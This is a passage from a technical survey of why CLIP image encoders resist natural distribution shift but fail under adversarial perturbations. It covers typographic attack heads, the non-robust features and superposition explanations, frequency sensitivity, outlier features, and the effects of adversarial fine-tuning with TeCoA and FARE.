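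*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. The attention heads that attended unusually strongly to text were also in the second half.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in the last 20% of layers of five CLIP models. They broke each head's output into simpler patterns and measured how strongly each pattern depended on patches containing text. They then stopped the highest-scoring heads from passing patch information to the class token.

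The intervention raised average accuracy on RTA-100, a set of images with misleading words, from 55.1% to 70.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images from 100 ImageNet classes fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%. These results show that the heads cause much of the weakness, although the search could not find any heads in earlier layers that also contribute.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), which presents a related method from the same team, also measured how often CLIP answered with the written word. The method reduced this rate from 42.0% to 14.4% for a ViT-H/14 on RTA-100.

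## The features CLIP learns

When written words in an image mislead CLIP, people can recognise the feature involved. Most adversarial perturbations look like faint noise, so the features they change in the image encoder are harder to identify. One influential explanation is that the perturbations change patterns that help classify ordinary pictures but people do not notice. If CLIP relies on such patterns, it could recognise both photographs and sketches and still fail after a tiny change to either.

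### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Take a task with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and scale the feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

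$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho .
$$

Here $\rho$ measures how well the feature agrees with the label, not effective robustness. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if enough agreement remains after an attacker has changed every image in the worst allowed way:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .
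$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the allowed perturbations, for example all changes of at most ε to each pixel value. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$.

For a linear feature $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the worst perturbation lowers $y\cdot f(x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so a feature with usefulness $\rho$ is left with

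$$
\rho-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .
$$

In the earlier linear example, an attack at 2/255 could shift the score by almost ten times its usual variation. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, even the best possible feature of that kind would fall to about −9 under attack. Such a feature could predict the label perfectly on ordinary images and the opposite label on attacked ones.

Ordinary training does not discourage non-robust features, because it minimizes the loss on unaltered images, and these features can lower that loss as much as robust ones.

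### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether real images contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same target.
3. They perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the target.
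4. They saved the perturbed image with the target as its label.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. It might contain pictures of dogs labelled "cat" and pictures of ships labelled "frog". These are the accuracies on the ordinary test images, for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet:

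| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because the visible content of those training images always pointed to the wrong class. If every dog had the label "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test set a cat. The new classifier must have learned largely from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary images, so the perturbations had added real evidence for the target class that people can't see.

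Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They built images that contained mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. They started each image from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the classifier's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original training image. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10. The new classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the attack-resistant classifier. The new images therefore helped against weak attacks, but a classifier trained on them in the ordinary way still learned non-robust features from them.

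The theory also suggests that a perturbation made for one network often fools another because both have learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this training. Perturbations made for the ResNet-152 in the RoZ benchmark barely affected CLIP's ViT-B/32, so by this reasoning the two networks share few non-robust features.

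### Surviving a sketch but not a perturbation

A feature's usefulness depends on the source of the images, so one can measure it separately on photographs and on sketches. Neither value determines what happens under attack. Suppose the task is to distinguish polar bears from brown bears, and consider three features with invented values:

| Feature | Photographs | Sketches | Photographs under attack |
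|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.60 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Shape of the head and body | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Fine pattern along the outline | 0.60 | 0.50 | −3.00 |

Average brightness is robust to attack because a perturbation of 2/255 can change it by at most 2/255, but it is useless for classifying black-and-white line drawings. The fine pattern remains useful in drawings, but an attacker can reverse it by changing many pixels slightly. A classifier that relied on this pattern would therefore resist the natural shift from photographs to drawings but fail under attack.

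CLIP's final score behaves like the fine pattern. When CLIP chooses between "dog" and "wolf", the score

$$
f(x)=\phi(x)\cdot(v_{\text{dog}}-v_{\text{wolf}})
$$

is itself a feature in this sense, apart from centring and scaling. Scores like this one are right for most of the renditions in ImageNet-R, but a perturbation of 2/255 is enough to make them wrong.

It is less certain that CLIP's perturbations add real evidence for the wrong class, because Ilyas and colleagues worked with classifiers trained on fixed labels. One could test this directly by perturbing images against CLIP, relabeling them as the wrong class, and checking whether a new model trained on them learns anything useful.

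### Adversarial examples that use no data feature

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. In a 2019 reply to their paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the result on CIFAR-10. Training on these images and their target labels gave 11.3% accuracy when the targets were random and 7.8% when a fixed rule chose them, about the same as guessing. Training on images with ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% and 33.4%.

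Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs". A bug exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights and changes no pattern that generally predicts the class. To find out how common bugs are, the team trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts. Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the average of the copies' predicted probabilities. They computed

$$
\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}},
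$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is its average between unaltered images of the original class $y$ and the wrong class $t$. A value near 1 means that the perturbation also changed the picture for the other copies, so it probably altered a feature of the data. A value near 0 means that it fooled only the network under attack.

The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1, for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

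| ε | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Likely bugs, ordinary training | Likely bugs, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs made up most of the successful attacks at the smallest perturbation size and almost none at the largest. SAM made bugs less common and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 to 79.1%, but it did not make the data features more robust. Changing them took an average perturbation of 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 for a network trained to resist attacks. This supports treating bugs and fragile data features as separate weaknesses, although Crawford and colleagues think real examples probably lie on a spectrum between them.

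It is unclear which weakness matters more for CLIP, because the study covers only ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. In RoZ, perturbations of about 0.001 typically fooled CLIP. That is about a quarter of 1/255, in the range where bugs dominated on CIFAR-10. But CLIP's input has 49 times as many pixel values, so an attacker can make a much larger total change at the same ε.

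The stability of CLIP's adversarial images also suggests that they rely on features of the data. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for 85.7% of adversarial images constructed to be bugs, while 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong answer. CLIP's adversarial images were also stable under the weak random noise that Xing and colleagues added, but the resemblance is only suggestive because that noise was a much milder disturbance than a crop or rotation.

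### Looking for robust features in CLIP

In *Understanding CLIP Robustness*, Galindo and Faria looked for robust features in CLIP's ViT-B/32 by using it to generate images. Earlier researchers had done this with classifiers trained to resist attacks. When they changed a picture to raise the classifier's confidence in a class, recognisable fur, feathers, eyes and noses appeared.

Galindo and Faria began with random pixels whose mean and spread matched those of real images of a class. They then used PGD to raise CLIP's probability for that class, limiting the total change to a Euclidean length of 40. The loss fell from 3.5 to 0.00003, meaning the probability rose from about 3% to over 99.99%, but the pictures still looked like noise.

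In a second test, they replaced a 60 by 60 pixel patch of a photograph with its average colour and tried to use CLIP to fill it in. They again used PGD to raise the probability of the correct class, this time with a penalty for changing pixels outside the patch. The loss fell from 3.8 to 0.0002, but the patch gained only a few nearly invisible squiggles. An attack-resistant classifier had filled such gaps with plausible content.

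Galindo and Faria infer from this that a model can resist natural distribution shift without robust features, which may matter only for adversarial robustness. Their evidence is thin for such a general claim, because they tested one small CLIP model and judged the pictures by eye.

The test also cannot show that robust features are missing. PGD makes whichever small changes raise the score fastest. If CLIP has both robust and non-robust features, and the non-robust ones respond more strongly to small changes, PGD will use only those. Fort and Whitaker obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP with their multi-resolution search, which would be hard to explain if CLIP had learned nothing that people can see. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a model can do well under natural shift even when non-robust features dominate its response to small pixel changes.

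### Sensitivity to different frequencies

Galindo and Faria also compared how CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet respond to coarse and fine patterns. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. The test adds one wave at a time to every picture:

$$
\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.
$$

$U_{i,j}$ is a wave with frequency $(i,j)$, scaled to length 1. The sign $r$ is randomly 1 or −1, and $v$ sets the strength. Plotting the error rate for each wave gives a map of the model's sensitivity, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

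On CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes, CLIP made more errors than the ResNet-50 when the added wave had a very low frequency, and fewer when it had one of the highest frequencies tested. Galindo and Faria suggest that natural robustness might be associated with greater reliance on low frequencies. But the two models differ in architecture, training images and training method, any of which could have caused the difference in errors.

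A later study, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems to find the opposite. It reports that the gradient of CLIP's loss, which an attacker follows, has about 90% of its energy in what the paper calls mid-to-high frequencies (90.21% for the same ViT-B/32 architecture). The paper concludes that CLIP is biased towards these frequencies and especially sensitive to changes in them.

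The 90% figure depends heavily on where the low band ends. Suppose the low band is a circle of radius 40, the default filter size in Nie and colleagues' defence. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the circle covers $\pi\cdot 40^2/224^2$, or 10.0%, of all frequencies. A gradient with its energy spread evenly across all frequencies would therefore have 90% of that energy outside the circle.

| CLIP encoder | Input size | Measured low-frequency share | Share with no preference, radius 40 |
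|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 9.79% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 11.02% | 10.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 10.74% | 10.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 336 | 5.23% | 4.5% |

On this assumption, the gradient is spread almost evenly across frequencies, and the 336-pixel model has a smaller low-frequency share mainly because its images contain more high frequencies. If the radius were 30, the low band would cover only 5.6% of the frequencies at 224 pixels, and each low frequency would have more energy than the average high one.

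The two studies can therefore both be right. Galindo and Faria compared two models under fixed waves of equal strength, while Nie and colleagues added up one model's gradient over many frequencies. CLIP could be less sensitive than a ResNet-50 to every high frequency and still have 90% of its gradient there, because most frequencies are high.

The studies also use "high" to mean different things. Galindo and Faria's ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, up to 31 waves across the picture in each direction. When Nie and colleagues perturbed one band at a time, they counted 0 to 30 as low, so most of the frequencies Galindo and Faria call high would be low by that measure. The CIFAR-10 map covers every frequency in those small pictures, but the finest pattern they can hold has just 16 waves across, which becomes coarse when CLIP's usual preprocessing enlarges the picture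 to 224 pixels.

Nie and colleagues have better evidence than the 90% figure that fine detail matters. When they confined an attack to low frequencies, it needed a perturbation of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. Part of this eightfold difference arises because the low-frequency attack has fewer directions available. But the rule from Fawzi and colleagues gives a factor of only about three for an attack confined to a random tenth of the directions, so CLIP also appears to resist small low-frequency changes better than high-frequency ones.

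They also blurred images to remove the mid-to-high frequencies and measured how far the embeddings moved. The embeddings of clean images moved gradually, while those of adversarial images moved sharply. This difference reliably separated clean from adversarial images on 15 datasets. The attacks were standard ones, not designed to survive blurring.

Nie and colleagues equate the fine patterns with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. The blurring result casts some doubt on this, because a non-robust feature must help predict the label, but CLIP's embeddings of clean images stay similar when much of the fine detail is removed. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so some of CLIP's sensitivity to fine detail may be left over from the start of training, as in the theorem from Melamed and colleagues, and have little to do with useful patterns.

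CLIP is also vulnerable to changes beyond fine detail. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that adjusts the colours of the whole picture without the usual limit on each pixel value. It lowered CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%, and their defence, which relies on low frequencies staying intact, raised it only to 3.7%.

### Outlier features as a sign of natural robustness

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) looked for a property that distinguishes naturally robust encoders from others. They compared 39 models across five architectures: zero-shot CLIP models with high effective robustness, versions of those models fine-tuned on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions.

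In many of the robust models, a few components of the image encoder's output were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these outlier features and detect them with kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are. For an output vector $h$ with $d$ components, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

$$
\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,
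$$

which they average over the ImageNet test images. Values drawn from a Gaussian distribution give about 3. If one of 512 such values were instead 20 standard deviations from the mean, the kurtosis would jump to about 100.

For every architecture, the robust zero-shot models had a kurtosis well above 3. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and effective robustness. The two also changed closely together as the weights of a zero-shot model were gradually blended with those of its fine-tuned version. The ImageNet classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models, which have little or no effective robustness, had a kurtosis near 3.

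The measure requires only ordinary test images, so it could indicate natural robustness before anyone collects a shifted test set. Some robust models had no outlier features, however, so a lack of them does not show that a model isn't robust. The link is also only a correlation. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness, which would fit the data-based explanation, but they did not test this.

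They also examined which directions in the encoder's output matter most to the classifier. In OpenAI's zero-shot Vision Transformers, the most important direction responded to textures that people labelled "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the strongest concepts were more specific, such as a tennis court for the ViT-B/32 and a martial arts gym for the ViT-B/16. CLIP's natural robustness therefore does not seem to require its most important direction to represent whole objects.

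The number of concepts a model represents did not reliably predict its robustness. In images labelled with 1,197 concepts, the team found that zero-shot CLIP models represented more of the concepts than ImageNet classifiers did. But some of the non-robust ImageNet-Captions models also represented many, so the team attributes this variety of concepts to language supervision.

Crabbé and colleagues did not test any of these models against adversarial attacks. Undefended CLIP models fail under such attacks, so outlier features do not indicate adversarial robustness.

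### Superposition

Crabbé and colleagues also found that a single direction in a CLIP model's output usually responded to several unrelated concepts. The average number of concepts per direction ranged from 3 for OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16 for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION. This is expected under superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

With more features than dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ its strength in an image. The network's internal state is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

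$$
v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).
$$

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each by only 0.1 adds 1.0 to the reading for "dog".

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed more of them into the same space, which is called superposition, and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

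Superposition is hard to measure in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for it indirectly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in the ResNets, so this part of the study cannot show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

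Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation should succeed. Their simplest network compresses the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then scores each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. The perturbation of a given length that most favours class $t$ over class $s$ is proportional to

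$$
W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).
$$

When the classes interfere, this perturbation also changes inputs that belong to neither $s$ nor $t$. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

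The team then trained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They attacked these models with ε = 2/255 and measured how each attack affected the eight classes other than the original and the target. They compared these effects with the ones predicted from interference between the class vectors.

| Width of the layer | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
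|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Interference predicts the form of the attacks very well when the layer is narrow. When the layer is wide enough for all ten classes, the correlation almost disappears, but robust accuracy hardly improves. Something other than crowding at the output must therefore make the wider networks vulnerable, possibly superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

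The table also shows that, within one family of models, accuracy on corrupted images rises with clean accuracy, while accuracy under adversarial attack stays low.

Neither study shows that superposition makes CLIP vulnerable. A shortage of dimensions for the class names cannot be the whole reason, because CLIP's accuracy under attack also falls to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, while CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Any decisive interference would have to occur among features inside the image encoder.

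Stevinson and colleagues ran an initial test on a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp. They used sparse autoencoders with 49,152 dictionary features for a 768-dimensional layer and compared 10,000 images before and after successful attacks. Replacing the last layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction restored the correct answer for 11% of the attacked images but made CLIP misclassify 14% of the clean ones. Most of the adversarial effect therefore passes through the dictionary features. The team presents this as a check that the method is usable on CLIP and has not yet tested whether those features interfere as the theory requires.

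## What adversarial training changes in CLIP

In adversarial training, a model learns from images that an attack has altered to fool it. This can help test whether CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shift and to adversarial perturbation have the same mechanism. If they did, a model that learned to resist small perturbations should also get better at recognizing sketches and unusual photographs.

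Ordinary training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image nearby:

$$
\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For each batch, a few steps of PGD find perturbations that raise the loss, and a training step then adjusts the weights to lower it. The next batch gets new perturbations computed from the new weights, which a fixed set of web images cannot supply.

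### Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers

Researchers first ran this experiment on ImageNet classifiers. Many of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested were adversarially trained, and these had little or no effective robustness on most natural shifts.

The exception was a pair of video tests, which group each central frame with neighbours that look nearly the same to a person. The ordinary score is accuracy on the central frames. For the shifted score, a model must classify every frame in a 20-frame neighbourhood correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other.

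This is the natural test most like an attack, because it takes the worst result from a group of very similar images. The benefit was also limited. On the hardest frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s, by 8.5 points on one test and 0.7 on the other. Their accuracy dropped less between the two scores, but it started lower.

### Why resisting attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

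Adversarial training can make a model less robust to natural distribution shift. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how this happens in a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$. Only the core features affect $Y$, while the spurious features correlate with the core ones, as grass does with cows in photos.

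With weights $\theta$, the model predicts $\theta\cdot X$. An attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ to the features. The worst choice increases the size of the error by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. If the features and noise are Gaussian and $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error, the loss under attack is

$$
\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2 .
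$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights as well as errors, and spurious features can help keep the weights small. Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and both always equal $Y$ during training. The model can then predict perfectly from either feature or a mixture of both. The table shows how much an attacker can add to the error with each choice, as a multiple of ε. In the last row, the spurious feature equals $3Y$ instead.

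| Core weight | Spurious weight | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the attacker has to divide a budget among the features, so spreading the weight over both the core and spurious features reduces the damage. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Relying on the spurious feature then helps only if it is larger than the core one, because a change of ε is smaller relative to it.

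Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. When they broke the correlation between the core and spurious features, performance dropped more for models that could use all five features than for models limited to the core ones.

The team then tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets on five image datasets, including ObjectNet. These models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did, especially after ℓ2 training. It also found that a spurious correlation could improve accuracy under attack if the correlation also held in the test images.

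Defences for CLIP mostly use ℓ∞ attacks, for which the theory predicts harm only if the misleading features are large. Backgrounds may well be large enough, since snow and grass differ by much more than 4/255 over much of a picture. But the theorem covers only linear regression and the experiments cover only ImageNet-style classifiers, so the effect on CLIP still needs to be tested.

### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

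Training CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute, and adversarial training often multiplies that by five to ten. Most researchers therefore start from OpenAI's pretrained model and train it further on adversarially perturbed images, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

An early method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It keeps the text encoder fixed and uses the prompts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the possible answers. For a photograph $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

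$$
\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}} .
$$

The encoder learns to place the attacked image near the text for its class and away from the texts for the other 999 ImageNet classes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the training loss includes no texts from outside ImageNet, so the encoder may lose its ability to match them. They also note that the loss depends only on an embedding's direction, so its length can drift, which harms systems such as LLaVA that use the encoder's output without normalizing it.

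Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimises

$$
\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .
$$

The new encoder should give the attacked picture the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the embedding also preserves its similarity to every possible text $t$:

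$$
\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\big)} .
$$

If an embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.05, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.01. CLIP would therefore still label a picture "dog" if its original similarity was 0.27 to "dog" and 0.24 to "wolf". The same bound holds with the attacked picture $z$ in place of $x$ in $\phi(x)$.

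In principle, FARE's objective doesn't require a trade-off between robustness to natural distribution shift and robustness to adversarial perturbation. If the loss reached zero on every natural image, including sketches, the new encoder would classify each attacked sketch exactly as the original encoder classifies the clean version. In practice, the loss stays above zero, and FARE trains only on ImageNet images.

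### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with both methods. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with 10 steps of PGD per image, and used about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. With each method, they trained one model at ε = 2/255 and another at 4/255. The "attacked" columns show robust accuracy at 2/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, attacked | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Sketch, attacked |
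|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 80.1% | 58.8% | 58.4% | 45.2% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 85.5% | 56.5% | 59.7% | 38.3% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 54.2% | 43.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 80.2% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 41.6% |

Resistance to attack carried over almost completely from photographs to renditions. The FARE model trained at 4/255 keeps 74% of its clean accuracy under attack on ImageNet, 77% on ImageNet-R and 73% on ImageNet-Sketch, although ImageNet contains very few renditions. What the encoder learned about small perturbations does not seem to depend much on a picture's style.

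Clean accuracy on renditions fell by 2.4 to 13.6 points on ImageNet-R and by up to 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch, where only the milder FARE model held steady. Accuracy fell much further on some tasks that have little in common with ImageNet. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it dropped from 62.6% to between 18.3% and 26.1%. The TeCoA model trained at 4/255 identified the make and model of a car 37.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP.

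The new encoders also protected LLaVA without any change to its language model. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score under attack at 2/255 rose from 4.0 to 57.1, while its score on clean pictures fell from 115.5 to 102.4. The gain under attack supports the earlier evidence that the weakness lies mainly in the image encoder.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same encoders on more of the natural shifts. Two of the fine-tuned encoders and the ResNet-101 that OpenAI used for comparison have almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the original CLIP. Differences in accuracy under shift among these models therefore approximate differences in effective robustness.

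| Test set | ResNet-101 | Original CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 68.9% | 53.4% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 70.8% | 40.6% | 19.8% |

Almost all the values in the last two columns are lower than those in the CLIP column, whereas they should be higher if resistance to attack also brought natural robustness. The drops vary widely. TeCoA keeps 84% of CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 on sketches and 73% on ImageNet-R, but only 19% on ObjectNet and none on ImageNet-V2.

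CLIP's natural robustness therefore seems to have at least two parts. Adversarial fine-tuning largely preserves its ability to recognise objects in unfamiliar media but badly damages its ability to cope with odd viewpoints and difficult photographs. Greater reliance on backgrounds could explain the loss on ObjectNet, as Moayeri and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers. Or the fine-tuned encoders may ignore fine detail, which matters more in a cluttered photograph than in a bold drawing.

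The 2026 audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found a similar result on ImageNet-A. The six FARE and TeCoA encoders it tested averaged 34.17%, below ordinary CLIP, despite comparable accuracy on ImageNet. These fine-tuned encoders also did worse than ordinary CLIP on RTA-100, the photographs with misleading words attached, averaging 31.6%. Maps of the regions that influenced their answers were smoother than CLIP's but still highlighted the writing. A large written word is far outside the 4/255 limit, so there was no reason to expect protection from it, but scoring below CLIP is a real drawback. The audit compares averages over whole families of models, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

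### A task that improves

Adversarial fine-tuning can improve clean performance on some tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests models on judging which of two images looks more like a third. On a set of synthetic pictures that vary in pose, colour, shape and number of objects, fine-tuning with FARE raised a CLIP ViT-B/32's agreement with people from 85.1% to 91.1% on clean images, and from 0.0% to 71.8% under attack at 4/255. TeCoA gave similar gains, and all the CLIP architectures tested improved.

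The same paper also describes an experiment that started with a plain grey image and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. This produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable version of the photograph's content with the FARE encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning thus makes the embedding most sensitive to patterns that people can see.

Such a change could help with judgments of overall appearance but hurt the recognition of car models or aircraft, where small details matter. It does not fit easily with the idea that adversarial training simply damages the encoder.

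### How much of the loss comes from ImageNet

Both methods fine-tune on ImageNet photographs, and ordinary training on ImageNet already reduces CLIP's effective robustness. The losses in the tables could therefore come from the perturbations, the choice of images, or both.

In TeCoA, the effect of the adversarial perturbations is hard to separate from the effect of fine-tuning on ImageNet. With ε set to zero, TeCoA is ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, which should lower effective robustness even without an attack. The model trained at 2/255 also gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, a clear sign that it adapted to that dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect severe overfitting to ImageNet.

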